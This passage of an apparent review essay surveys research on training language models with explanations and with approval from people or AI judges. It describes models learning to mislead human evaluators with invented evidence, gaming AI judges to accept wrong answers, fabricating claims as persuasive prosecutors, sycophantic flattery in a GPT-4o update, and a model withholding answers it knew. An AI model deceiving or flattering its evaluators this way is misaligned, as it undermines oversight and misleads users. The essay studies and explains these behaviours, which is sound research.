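Researchers can test whether the content of an explanation matters by corrupting it and training on the result. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to rate conversations from 1 to 5 for how natural, complete and relevant the replies were. Some copies learned from ratings alone and others from ratings with explanations. The copies trained with explanations predicted the ratings better in all 18 comparisons, one for each of the three qualities in each of six collections of conversations.

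They then replaced the explanations with random words. Words from a dictionary helped little. Words drawn from the real explanations, in random order, gave better results than ratings alone. Words from explanations of the same rating did better still, and the real explanations worked best.

Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra words act as noise that keeps the model from memorising its training examples, but scrambled words can also carry information. If "repetitive" appears mostly beside low ratings for naturalness, a model can learn what lowers the rating without following an argument. Only the additional improvement from using real explanations instead of scrambled words could come from coherent reasons.

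The answer key was also weaker than in mathematics. Each "right" rating was an average of 12 ratings by three other models, so a lower error mostly meant closer agreement with those models. In a limited check against human ratings, explanations reduced the squared error for naturalness by a third on 500 conversations that pairs of experts had rated identically.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) chose a task in which a program could check every step of the reasoning. Their models had to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The training examples came from A* search, a standard algorithm that at each step explores the cell with the lowest total of distance travelled from the start and estimated distance left. The algorithm prints a line whenever it lists or explores a cell. A model trained on these traces writes its own trace before giving a path, and the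 checking program replays the trace to look for illegal steps, such as walking into a wall.

Some models learned from correct traces, while others learned from swapped traces, which paired each maze and its correct path with the trace from a different maze. The experimenters then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths. The table shows results on new mazes of the kind used in training.

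| Training mazes and text | Correct paths | Correct paths after reinforcement learning | Valid traces among correct paths, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, path only | 10.0% | not tested | no traces |
| No loops, correct traces | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1%, then 98.2% |
| No loops, swapped traces | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0%, then 0% |
| Loops allowed, correct traces | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1%, then 43.4% |
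| Loops allowed, swapped traces | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0%, then 0% |

Writing a trace helped enormously, even when the trace was for the wrong maze. Reinforcement learning made the paths more accurate in every case. Valid traces became slightly more common in one model but much rarer in another, so rising accuracy did not indicate better reasoning in the second model.

These results seem to conflict with those of Zelikman and colleagues, whose model stopped improving when it trained on bad reasoning. A further experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues may explain the difference. When they swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They conclude that it matters more for traces to be consistent than correct. The faulty working in the addition problems came from random variation, so it was probably inconsistent as well as wrong.

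The maze models had only about 380 million parameters and had never learned a human language. The validity test was also strict, because a single illegal step made a whole trace invalid. Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from ordinary text, but the task was still mazes. The experiment shows that useless reasons can accompany large gains in accuracy, but the content of reasons could still matter in medicine or law, where a stated premise may supply information the model needs.

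### Training on reasons for a judgment

In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to ordinary judgment. Models had to predict whether an image would persuade people of a message, such as "Make coffee at home". The correct answers came from human ratings of the images, and the experimenters used only images on which at least 75% of the votes agreed.

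Larger models wrote the explanations for training after they were given the right answer. Their instructions varied in whether to consider only the evidence for a verdict or the evidence on both sides, and in whether to discuss the whole scene or its details. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on persuasive images and its accuracy on unpersuasive ones, so guessing scores 50%.

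| Model | Untrained, answer only | Untrained, reasons first | Trained on answers | Reinforcement learning on the final answer, with reasons | Trained on reasons and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.2% | 61.9% | 74.6% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 65.2% | 56.9% | 73.7% | 55.3% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.7% | 55.2% | 72.1% | 66.7% | 75.7% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 50.6% | 52.0% | 72.9% | 56.1% | 72.5% |

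Models that had not been trained to give reasons usually did worse when asked for them. This was true of three of the four untrained models. When Lee and colleagues asked the models trained on answers to give reasons before answering, balanced accuracy fell by 5.5 to 9.4 points. The untrained models tended to cite anything in the image related to the message. One judged an image persuasive because it showed a coffee machine, although people had found the image unpersuasive.

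Training on reasons removed this penalty but added little beyond training on answers alone, with differences ranging from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 3.6. Reinforcement learning did worse than answer-only training on all four models. Lee and colleagues suspect that it reinforced an existing tendency to call images persuasive. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a model with that tendency often earns the reward regardless of the reasons it gives.

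The explanations did become more accurate descriptions of the images. An AI judge found that the image supported 79.3% of them, compared with 61.5% for untrained models. To test whether the verdict depended on the cited evidence, the experimenters edited each image to weaken that evidence and checked whether the model became less confident. On average, confidence fell less often in the models trained on reasons than in the untrained ones, so their explanations were less closely connected to their verdicts. The study was small, with about 823 training examples and 206 test examples, and the AI judge agreed only moderately with people about what the images supported.

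### Rewarding the steps or the whole proof

An obvious way to discourage right answers reached by faulty reasoning is to grade the reasoning steps. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers alone, using grade-school mathematics problems. Both produced about as many right answers, and feedback on final answers needed less labelling. But to get correct steps as well, they needed feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it. Their best system reduced the share of right answers with faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

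On harder problems, grading each step also improved the answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps of mathematical solutions. They trained a process reward model to estimate the chance that each step was correct, and multiplied these estimates to score a whole solution, so a ten-step solution in which each step was 95% likely to be correct would score about 60%. Given 1,860 attempts at each problem, the process reward model picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time. A reward model trained only on final answers did so 72.4% of the time.

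That experiment tested how well the reward model could choose among finished solutions, without using it to train the model that wrote them. Training a model on the reward model's scores is riskier, because the model can learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that, without some other constraint, step-level rewards can make training unstable and produce long or unnecessary reasoning. According to *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025), step-level methods work well in mathematics and coding, where the logic is clear, but are hard to extend to open-ended subjects.

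A proof has to be judged as a whole because it usually has no final number to check. If the proof is in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step, so a lucky guess gets no credit. A proof in ordinary language needs a grader. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained both a proof grader and a proof writer for *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). Experts scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the grader learned to list a proof's flaws and predict the score.

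This recreated the problem of lucky answers in the grader, which could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws. DeepSeek therefore trained another model to check whether the flaws were real, and based part of the grader's reward on that check. The proof-writing model earned reward for good proofs and for assessing its own proofs accurately, so it could gain by reporting a gap it couldn't close. With many attempts and revisions for each problem, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a notoriously difficult exam for university students.

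In a mathematical proof, the justification itself has to be correct, so training a model to give good justifications is nearly the same as training it to be correct. But this relies on experts agreeing on what counts as a gap in a proof. Experts may agree on that in mathematics but not on whether a moral argument has gone wrong.

### Training explanations to match the model

A proof can be correct without describing how the model found it. Several groups have recently trained models for faithfulness instead, rewarding explanations for reporting what determined the answer, whether or not the answer is right. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used a very simple kind of explanation, the single word that most affected how the model classified a text. To find that word, they hid each word in turn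 and measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell. They then trained the model to name the word with the largest effect. They counted an explanation as faithful if hiding the named word changed the answer.

Doi and colleagues found that faithfulness and accuracy did not always rise together. When they trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the correct answers to a sentiment task, its accuracy rose from 71% to 90%, but the share of faithful explanations stayed at 14%. Training it instead on the influential words raised that share to 26% and accuracy to 79%. When the task was classifying news stories by topic, the same kind of training raised faithfulness from 19% to 28%, while accuracy fell from 82% to 60%. Doi and colleagues describe classification performance as not significantly changed, which is hard to reconcile with that 22-point drop.

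Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning to teach models when to mention an influence on their answers. In their illustration, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When "secretly" is added before "stayed late", the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation should mention the added word because it changed the answer. The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an influential addition or leaves out one that had no effect, and 0 otherwise. Half the additions in the training data were influential, so a model that always or never mentioned them would earn an average reward of only 0.5.

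Cheah and colleagues measured faithfulness as the correlation between an addition's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation. This correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664 in models with 8 billion parameters. The model wrote each explanation after choosing its answer, so even an after-the-fact explanation can become more informative about what drove the choice. The researchers did not measure whether task accuracy changed. They also identified the influential additions before training began, and the model's decisions may have shifted during training.

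A broader test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) gave a second model, the simulator, a question together with the first model's reasoning and answer. The simulator then predicted the first model's answer to an altered version of the question, and training rewarded the reasoning if the prediction was right. In one setting, the original question contained a cue, such as a professor's opinion, that the altered version left out. To predict correctly, the simulator had to know whether the cue had changed the first model's answer.

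After training on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 87% of the cases where a cue had changed the answer, up from 12%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. When the altered questions were more varied, such as asking for the least instead of the most, prediction improved by only about 2 points. Some of that gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from better explanations. Training on cues that favoured an answer also helped little with cues that counted against one. Task accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points. Hase and Potts think a reward for correct answers could prevent this drop.

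*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to general descriptions of behaviour. A model stated a rule for which requests it would refuse, and was rewarded if the rule matched what it did when given such requests separately. To test the rules, another model wrote requests that the first model would refuse if it followed them. The first model refused 36% of these requests before training and 92% after. Its accuracy on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, changed by no more than about two points, though the test used only 200 questions.

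This objective can reward empty explanations. In early attempts, models often ended up reporting that they followed the principle "be safe", which fits almost any behaviour. Pres and colleagues therefore asked for specific conditions and used several AI judges with different ethical outlooks, which would probably disagree about what a vague rule required. Behaviour can also change to fit the explanation. A model that says it refuses everything and then does so is consistent, so Pres and colleagues penalised needless refusals when they trained behaviour.

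Training can make an explanation faithful without improving a bad answer, as one of Hase and Potts's examples shows. A woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model notes the user's opinion, reasons that eating the doughnut was a minor matter and answers no, without saying that the opinion affected its answer. After training, it reasons that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that people would typically judge it unacceptable. It then says it will adjust its response to fit the user's view, and answers no.

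## Training on the approval of people and AI judges

For many questions, no program can check the answer against a key. Developers can instead reward a model when a person or an AI judge approves of its answer, but either may approve a wrong answer.

### How approval pays for persuasion

Suppose an AI judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the model is right 60% of the time. If each accepted answer gets a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64.

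If the model raises its accuracy by ten points, to 70%, the reward becomes 0.68. If its accuracy stays at 60% but its wrong answers become plausible enough that the judge accepts 60% of them, the reward becomes 0.72. Training favours whichever change is easier to learn.

In general, the reward is R = aT + (1 − a)F, where a is accuracy, T is the share of right answers the judge accepts and F is the share of wrong answers it accepts. An extra point of accuracy adds T − F points of reward, and an extra point of false acceptance adds 1 − a. In the example, both gains start at 0.4. Once the judge accepts 60% of wrong answers, a point of accuracy adds only 0.2, because the judge treats right and wrong answers more alike. Persuading the judge to accept more wrong answers therefore weakens the incentive to be right. A model that is already right 90% of the time has less incentive to persuade, because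 it has few wrong answers left to defend and gains only 0.1 from an extra point of false acceptance.

An answer key accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, so the reward equals accuracy and style doesn't affect it. A judge who can't tell right answers from wrong ones accepts both at the same rate (T = F), so greater accuracy doesn't increase the reward.

### Human evaluators before and after training

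*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. It used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, the model chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. In APPS, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all of that problem's tests, of which there were 34 on average.

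Human verdicts were too expensive to collect throughout training, so Wen and colleagues used substitutes. For the reading questions, one reward model predicted people's verdicts on answers with arguments, and another predicted the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests.

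Real people then judged the outputs without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after training. For the reading questions, 35 experienced readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. For the programs, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
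|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, but false acceptance rose by 24.1 points on the reading questions with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on programming. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance on the trained model's answers.

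Carelessness doesn't explain the change. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. In each of the three set-ups, error rates rose for at least 71% of evaluators.

The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented or selectively quoted evidence was more believable. Its programs were harder to read but more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. In one case where both versions of the model wrote incorrect programs, the earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the evaluator tried.

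As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models using correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and false acceptance rose much less. On the reading questions, evaluators often said they were unsure, because this training had not improved the explanations. These results match what the reward formula predicts when style is not rewarded.

### The dispute over that experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the models lacked important information during training. On the reading task, the model received only 482 tokens of each story. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story.

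This is close to the extreme case in which T equals F. A reward model without access to the story can hardly distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, so it can't reward accuracy much, but it can still reward arguments that sound good. The model being trained usually couldn't find the answer either, so it had little to improve except its arguments.

When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the reward rose while accuracy fell somewhat. Each trained model also gave the same letter, A or B, on about 98% of questions. The researchers then switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that accepts longer inputs, so that they could give the full story to both the model and the reward model. They also had the model reason before answering and revised the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose along with the reward, from 49% to 72%.

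Chandna and colleagues also went back to the shortened stories while keeping the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text seems to have prevented the model from learning to answer correctly. But the original pattern, in which reward rose and accuracy fell, did not return. The newer model or the revised instructions must therefore explain part of the difference, although Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. Their definition of reward hacking also requires accuracy to fall, so it excludes a model that becomes more convincing while its accuracy stays flat.

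Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They argued that people working under time pressure can't check a long article for every answer, and that many developers shorten long inputs to save computation. They had never told the model to deceive anyone or directly rewarded deception, but they accepted that the line between intended and unintended deception is open to debate.

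Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper did not mention these limits and presented the training as standard practice. A developer who wanted correct answers would try to give the model enough text to find them. The time-pressure argument is also weaker for the answering model than for the reward model, since human judges' lack of time doesn't justify hiding the story from the model that has to answer.

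In their re-examination, Chandna and colleagues repaired the reading task with the general reward model but did not rerun the human study, the task-specific reward model or the programming task. The original code for the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Even so, Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

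The control also complicates Wen and colleagues' account of the reading task. Accuracy improved when they rewarded correctness directly, so the model apparently had some room to improve, assuming it was given the same shortened stories in that run.

The human measurements still show that evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training. But the reading experiment is better evidence about training with a reward source that lacks access to the relevant facts than about ordinary RLHF.

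### When an AI judge supplies the reward

AI judges are cheap enough to use throughout training, so researchers can compare the judge's approval with an answer key at every stage. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model answer grade-school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the key. Training then made the accepted answers more probable than the rejected ones.

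During training, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. At the start, the model was right 20.9% of the time, and the judge accepted 96.4% of right answers and 65.1% of wrong ones. The reward formula therefore gives 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716, which matches the starting acceptance rate. From there, a one-point increase in the share of wrong answers accepted would raise the reward by 0.79 points, while a one-point increase in accuracy would raise it by only 0.31. Training raised the share of wrong answers accepted to about 91%.

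When Zhou rewarded answers that matched the answer key and kept the rest of the training the same, accuracy rose by three points and the judge did not become noticeably more lenient. This links the inflated approval to the judge's reward rather than to the training method.

Other judges also accepted many of the new mistakes. A panel of three models from different developers accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% after, counting an answer as accepted only if all three agreed. The newly convincing answers were shorter on average, so greater length does not explain why the judges accepted them.

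The model was inaccurate because Zhou had required a format that did not allow reasoning. When models could reason first, they were right 76% to 88% of the time. After training, acceptance exceeded their accuracy by only 9 to 13 points, compared with 74 points in the main experiment. The gap cannot exceed the model's error rate, so persuasion can raise acceptance furthest above accuracy on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

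When the judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing the model's, false acceptance fell from 72% to about 1%. This worked because the judge could solve nearly all of the problems itself. The method offers much less protection when the judge can't find the answer.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) let small models write full solutions to the same kind of problem and trained them against judges of varying ability. The table shows results for five of the twelve model-judge pairs and for two models trained on the answer key.

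| Source of reward | Model trained | Accuracy, before and after | Answers the judge accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33%, then 2% | 62%, then 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33%, then 9% | 68%, then 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33%, then 25% | 57%, then 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33%, then 33% | 47%, then 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61%, then 61% | 66%, then 78% |
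| Answer key | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33%, then 32% | no judge |
| Answer key | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61%, then 65% | no judge |

Acceptance rose in all eleven pairs for which Wang recorded it, but no pair gained more than four points of accuracy at any stage. In a larger test, training with the answer key raised the bigger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave the smaller model no clear gain. The bigger model's failure to improve can therefore be attributed to the judge, but perhaps not the smaller model's.

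The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a wrong answer to a problem about three children's drawings. Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The model correctly calculates 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41. Checking the last line would have exposed the error.

Judges that were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones before training generally accepted fewer additional mistakes after it. But better judges did not make the models more accurate. Training with the strongest judge in the table did no damage but had no measurable benefit.

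The same pattern appears in the AI-judge baseline of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where reward rose as accuracy declined. But this pattern isn't inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge whose reward tracks the probability that an answer is right. During training, the model's average reward never exceeded its true accuracy, and longer answers didn't receive higher rewards. A reward that tracked correctness still didn't guarantee fast learning. In 57% of the groups of eight answers used for training, the answers were all right or all wrong, so the judge couldn't rank a right answer above a wrong one.

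Judges can also do harm by being too strict. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied models that could answer "I don't know". One judge wrongly rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The trained model then declined to answer 98% of new questions of that type. When the researchers blocked "I don't know", it answered 94% of them correctly, so it had learned to withhold answers it still knew.

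### Rewarding a change of belief and nothing else

The judges in the experiments so far were supposed to reward correctness, but some tasks, such as selling or negotiating, reward persuasion itself. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to act as prosecutors in cases from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify claims that had no basis in it.

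A larger AI model played a juror and reported its probability of convicting the defendant after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was the total increase in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The reward did not depend on whether the defendant was guilty or the argument was honest.

A sceptical juror began with a 10% probability of conviction, which the smaller model raised by 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also misrepresented real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror to agree. Fabrication also increased in two tasks the models had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

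Across 8,800 conversations, logical argument was associated with larger changes in belief, but so were fabrication and misrepresentation. The reward did not distinguish honest methods from dishonest ones, so training could increase the use of whichever worked.

Wei, Desai and colleagues asked the models whether the invented claims were true to the record. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising that the same claims were false, and they made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the argument than when asked separately. This suggests that some fabrications were errors the model didn't recognise rather than deliberate deception, although a model can make an unsupported claim without believing it.

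The researchers tried several remedies:

- **Instructions.** Describing acceptable and unacceptable tactics in the prompt reduced misconduct at first, but the benefit faded as training continued to reward belief change alone. Some models noted in their reasoning that a tactic was forbidden and then used it.
- **Honest examples.** Training on clean arguments beforehand also helped at first. Examples written by a stronger model had a more lasting effect than the models' own, but they did not prevent the decline.
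- **Penalties.** Subtracting reward for each unacceptable tactic reduced the number of such tactics by 55% to 57%. Combining penalties and instructions with the stronger model's examples reduced it by 61% to 72% and preserved more of the models' persuasiveness.
- **Detection.** Training the models to identify fabrications made them almost perfect at the task, but they used about as many unacceptable tactics as before.

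The last result suggests that a model's ability to recognise false claims helps little if training still rewards it for making them. Penalties worked better, though they reduced pressure tactics more than distortions of the evidence. The same AI model played the juror, identified unacceptable tactics for the penalty and measured the improvement. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from tactics that this model failed to notice.

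### Persuading people about politics

An AI juror may respond to false claims differently from a person. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom who discussed political issues with language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation, and the researchers measured persuasion by comparing them with people who had no such conversation. They assessed the models' factual claims with an AI system validated against professional fact-checkers.

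To make a chatbot more persuasive, researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. This method doesn't retrain the chatbot, but it pushes the replies people read toward persuasiveness, as retraining would.

For the openly available Llama models, this selection increased persuasion by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training the models to imitate persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points, with no clear gain in persuasion.

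The largest difference was between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The version from March 2025 was 3.50 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI had not published how the two versions' training differed, so this comparison can't show that a reward for approval was responsible.

People seemed to respond to the amount of information rather than to falsehood itself. Each additional factual claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasion. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Only 62% of those claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

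In another condition, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information. It made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. They conclude that inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of making many claims than the cause of persuasion. In the Old Bailey experiment, by contrast, fabrication was associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. The two studies differ in their task, their measure of false claims, and whether their audience was human, so either result may be specific to its setting.

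The study shows that pressure to persuade can make the supporting facts less accurate. Because the political positions in these conversations had no answer key, it can't show whether that pressure led people to better or worse political conclusions.

### Agreement as a route to approval

A model can also win approval by telling people what they already believe. Researchers call this sycophancy when the facts or sound judgment point the other way. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues found human evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training language models to score well on models of those preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement.

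In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when such a preference makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The reward is r, and β sets how strongly training optimises for it.

Suppose a user states a false belief and the model agrees 30% of the time before training. If the average multiplier is 2 for replies that agree and 1 for replies that correct the user, the rate of agreement after training is (0.3 × 2)/(0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1), or about 46%. The same reward would raise a 1% rate of agreement only to about 2%, so it adds little agreement when the model already reliably rejects the false belief.

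Whether training increases sycophancy depends on the average multiplier, not the average reward. Even if corrections earn more on average, strong training can still increase sycophancy when a few agreeable replies score very highly. Shapira and colleagues also separate two causes mathematically. Biased preferences can make the reward favour agreement, and training then amplifies whatever agreement the model already shows. In their experiments, reward models often favoured agreement, and this changed behaviour in every configuration they considered. They propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeable replies to stop sycophancy from increasing.

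Sycophancy takes less persuasion than getting someone to accept a new claim, but it exploits the same weakness in the reward. If people demand less support for conclusions they like, a model can earn approval by changing its conclusion to suit them and then writing a justification for it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28 because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

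OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

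The review before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called that the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user ratings are good.

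This episode shows that a major developer can train a model on approval, test it for approval and miss a serious fault. It is weaker evidence of how much damage the ratings did, because OpenAI changed several things at once, gave its own account of the causes and did not report any change in the accuracy of the model's answers.

The ratings also came from ordinary users during their own conversations. Annotators, whom developers recruit to compare answers, may have instructions to check facts and usually have no personal stake in the conclusion. Chandna and colleagues stress this difference. They accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in deployed systems, but doubt that the experiment by Wen and colleagues reveals much about ordinary training on annotators' preferences.

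### What survives the dispute

Models trained on approval have a well-established incentive to persuade whenever they make mistakes and more convincing writing can get more of those mistakes accepted. In the experiments with AI judges, models responded to that incentive, and Zhou's comparison with an answer key shows that the reward caused the effect.

Researchers don't yet know how strongly ordinary annotator feedback has this effect. It depends on how often the model is wrong, how well annotators can detect its errors and how easily the model can learn to answer correctly instead. The increases of 18 to 24 points in false acceptance are not reliable estimates of the usual effect, because information was missing during training. The repaired experiment shows that accuracy can rise with a reward learned from human preferences, but not whether people found the remaining errors harder to spot.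 To find out, researchers would need to repeat the human study with complete stories and compare a model trained on annotators' preferences with one trained on the answer key.

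## What a justification does to the reader's judgment

Training changes a model's answers and justifications together. Experiments that keep the answers fixed and vary only the justification show how the justification alone affects a reader's judgment.

### Measuring discrimination and strictness separately

Signal detection theory puts separate numbers on a reader's discrimination and acceptance threshold. Let CRR be the share of wrong answers that a reader rejects, and IRR the share of right answers that the reader rejects. Then

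d' = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½[z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discrimination, d', is 0 if the reader rejects right and wrong answers equally often, and it grows as the two rates move apart. The acceptance threshold, c, is 0 for a reader who leans neither way and negative for one inclined to accept. A justification that only makes the reader more lenient, like justification A in the 100-answer example, lowers c and leaves d' roughly unchanged.

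Cai and colleagues applied these formulas to 14 AI judges. Without an explanation, the judges on average rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right ones. The z values are −0.192 and −0.729, so d' is 0.54 and c is −0.46. When a chain of thought came with each answer, the judges rejected 28.6% of wrong answers and 11.7% of right ones. The z values drop to −0.565 and −1.190, so d' is 0.63 and c is −0.88.

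Most of the change is in the threshold, c. If the judges had lowered c to −0.88 and kept a d' of 0.54, they would have rejected about 27% of wrong answers and 13% of right ones, which is close to the actual rates.

This calculation uses rates averaged over the judges. Cai and colleagues instead calculated c and d' for each judge and then averaged them, and found that c fell by 0.45 and d' rose by 0.09. The 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from −0.10 to 0.31, so the chain of thought may not have improved discrimination.

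### Fourteen AI judges

Judges from five model families checked answers to 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the answers, 96 wrong and 84 right, along with the explanations. Each judge saw the image and rated the answer on a four-point scale from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. The last two columns of the table again use the averaged rates.

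| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.63 | −0.88 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | −0.84 |
| Empty explanation | 45.5% | 25.1% | 0.56 | −0.39 |
| Reasoning from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.56 | 0.38 |

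Across all the texts the judges read, d' stayed between 0.54 and 0.63, while c varied widely. The two control conditions show that the judges were responding to content. The empty explanations, which mentioned salient features and spatial arrangement but named nothing in the image, made judges slightly stricter. Reasoning borrowed from another question made all 14 judges stricter. Text apparently lowers a judge's threshold only if it supports the specific answer to the question being judged.

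Plain explanations misled the judges as much as arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques did. Cai and colleagues had three models rate how heavily each technique relied on rhetoric, and the ratings did not correlate with how much the technique misled the judges. Threats lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points, and packing in information lowered it by 14.4. A model trained against such a judge could therefore get its wrong answers accepted just by explaining them plainly.

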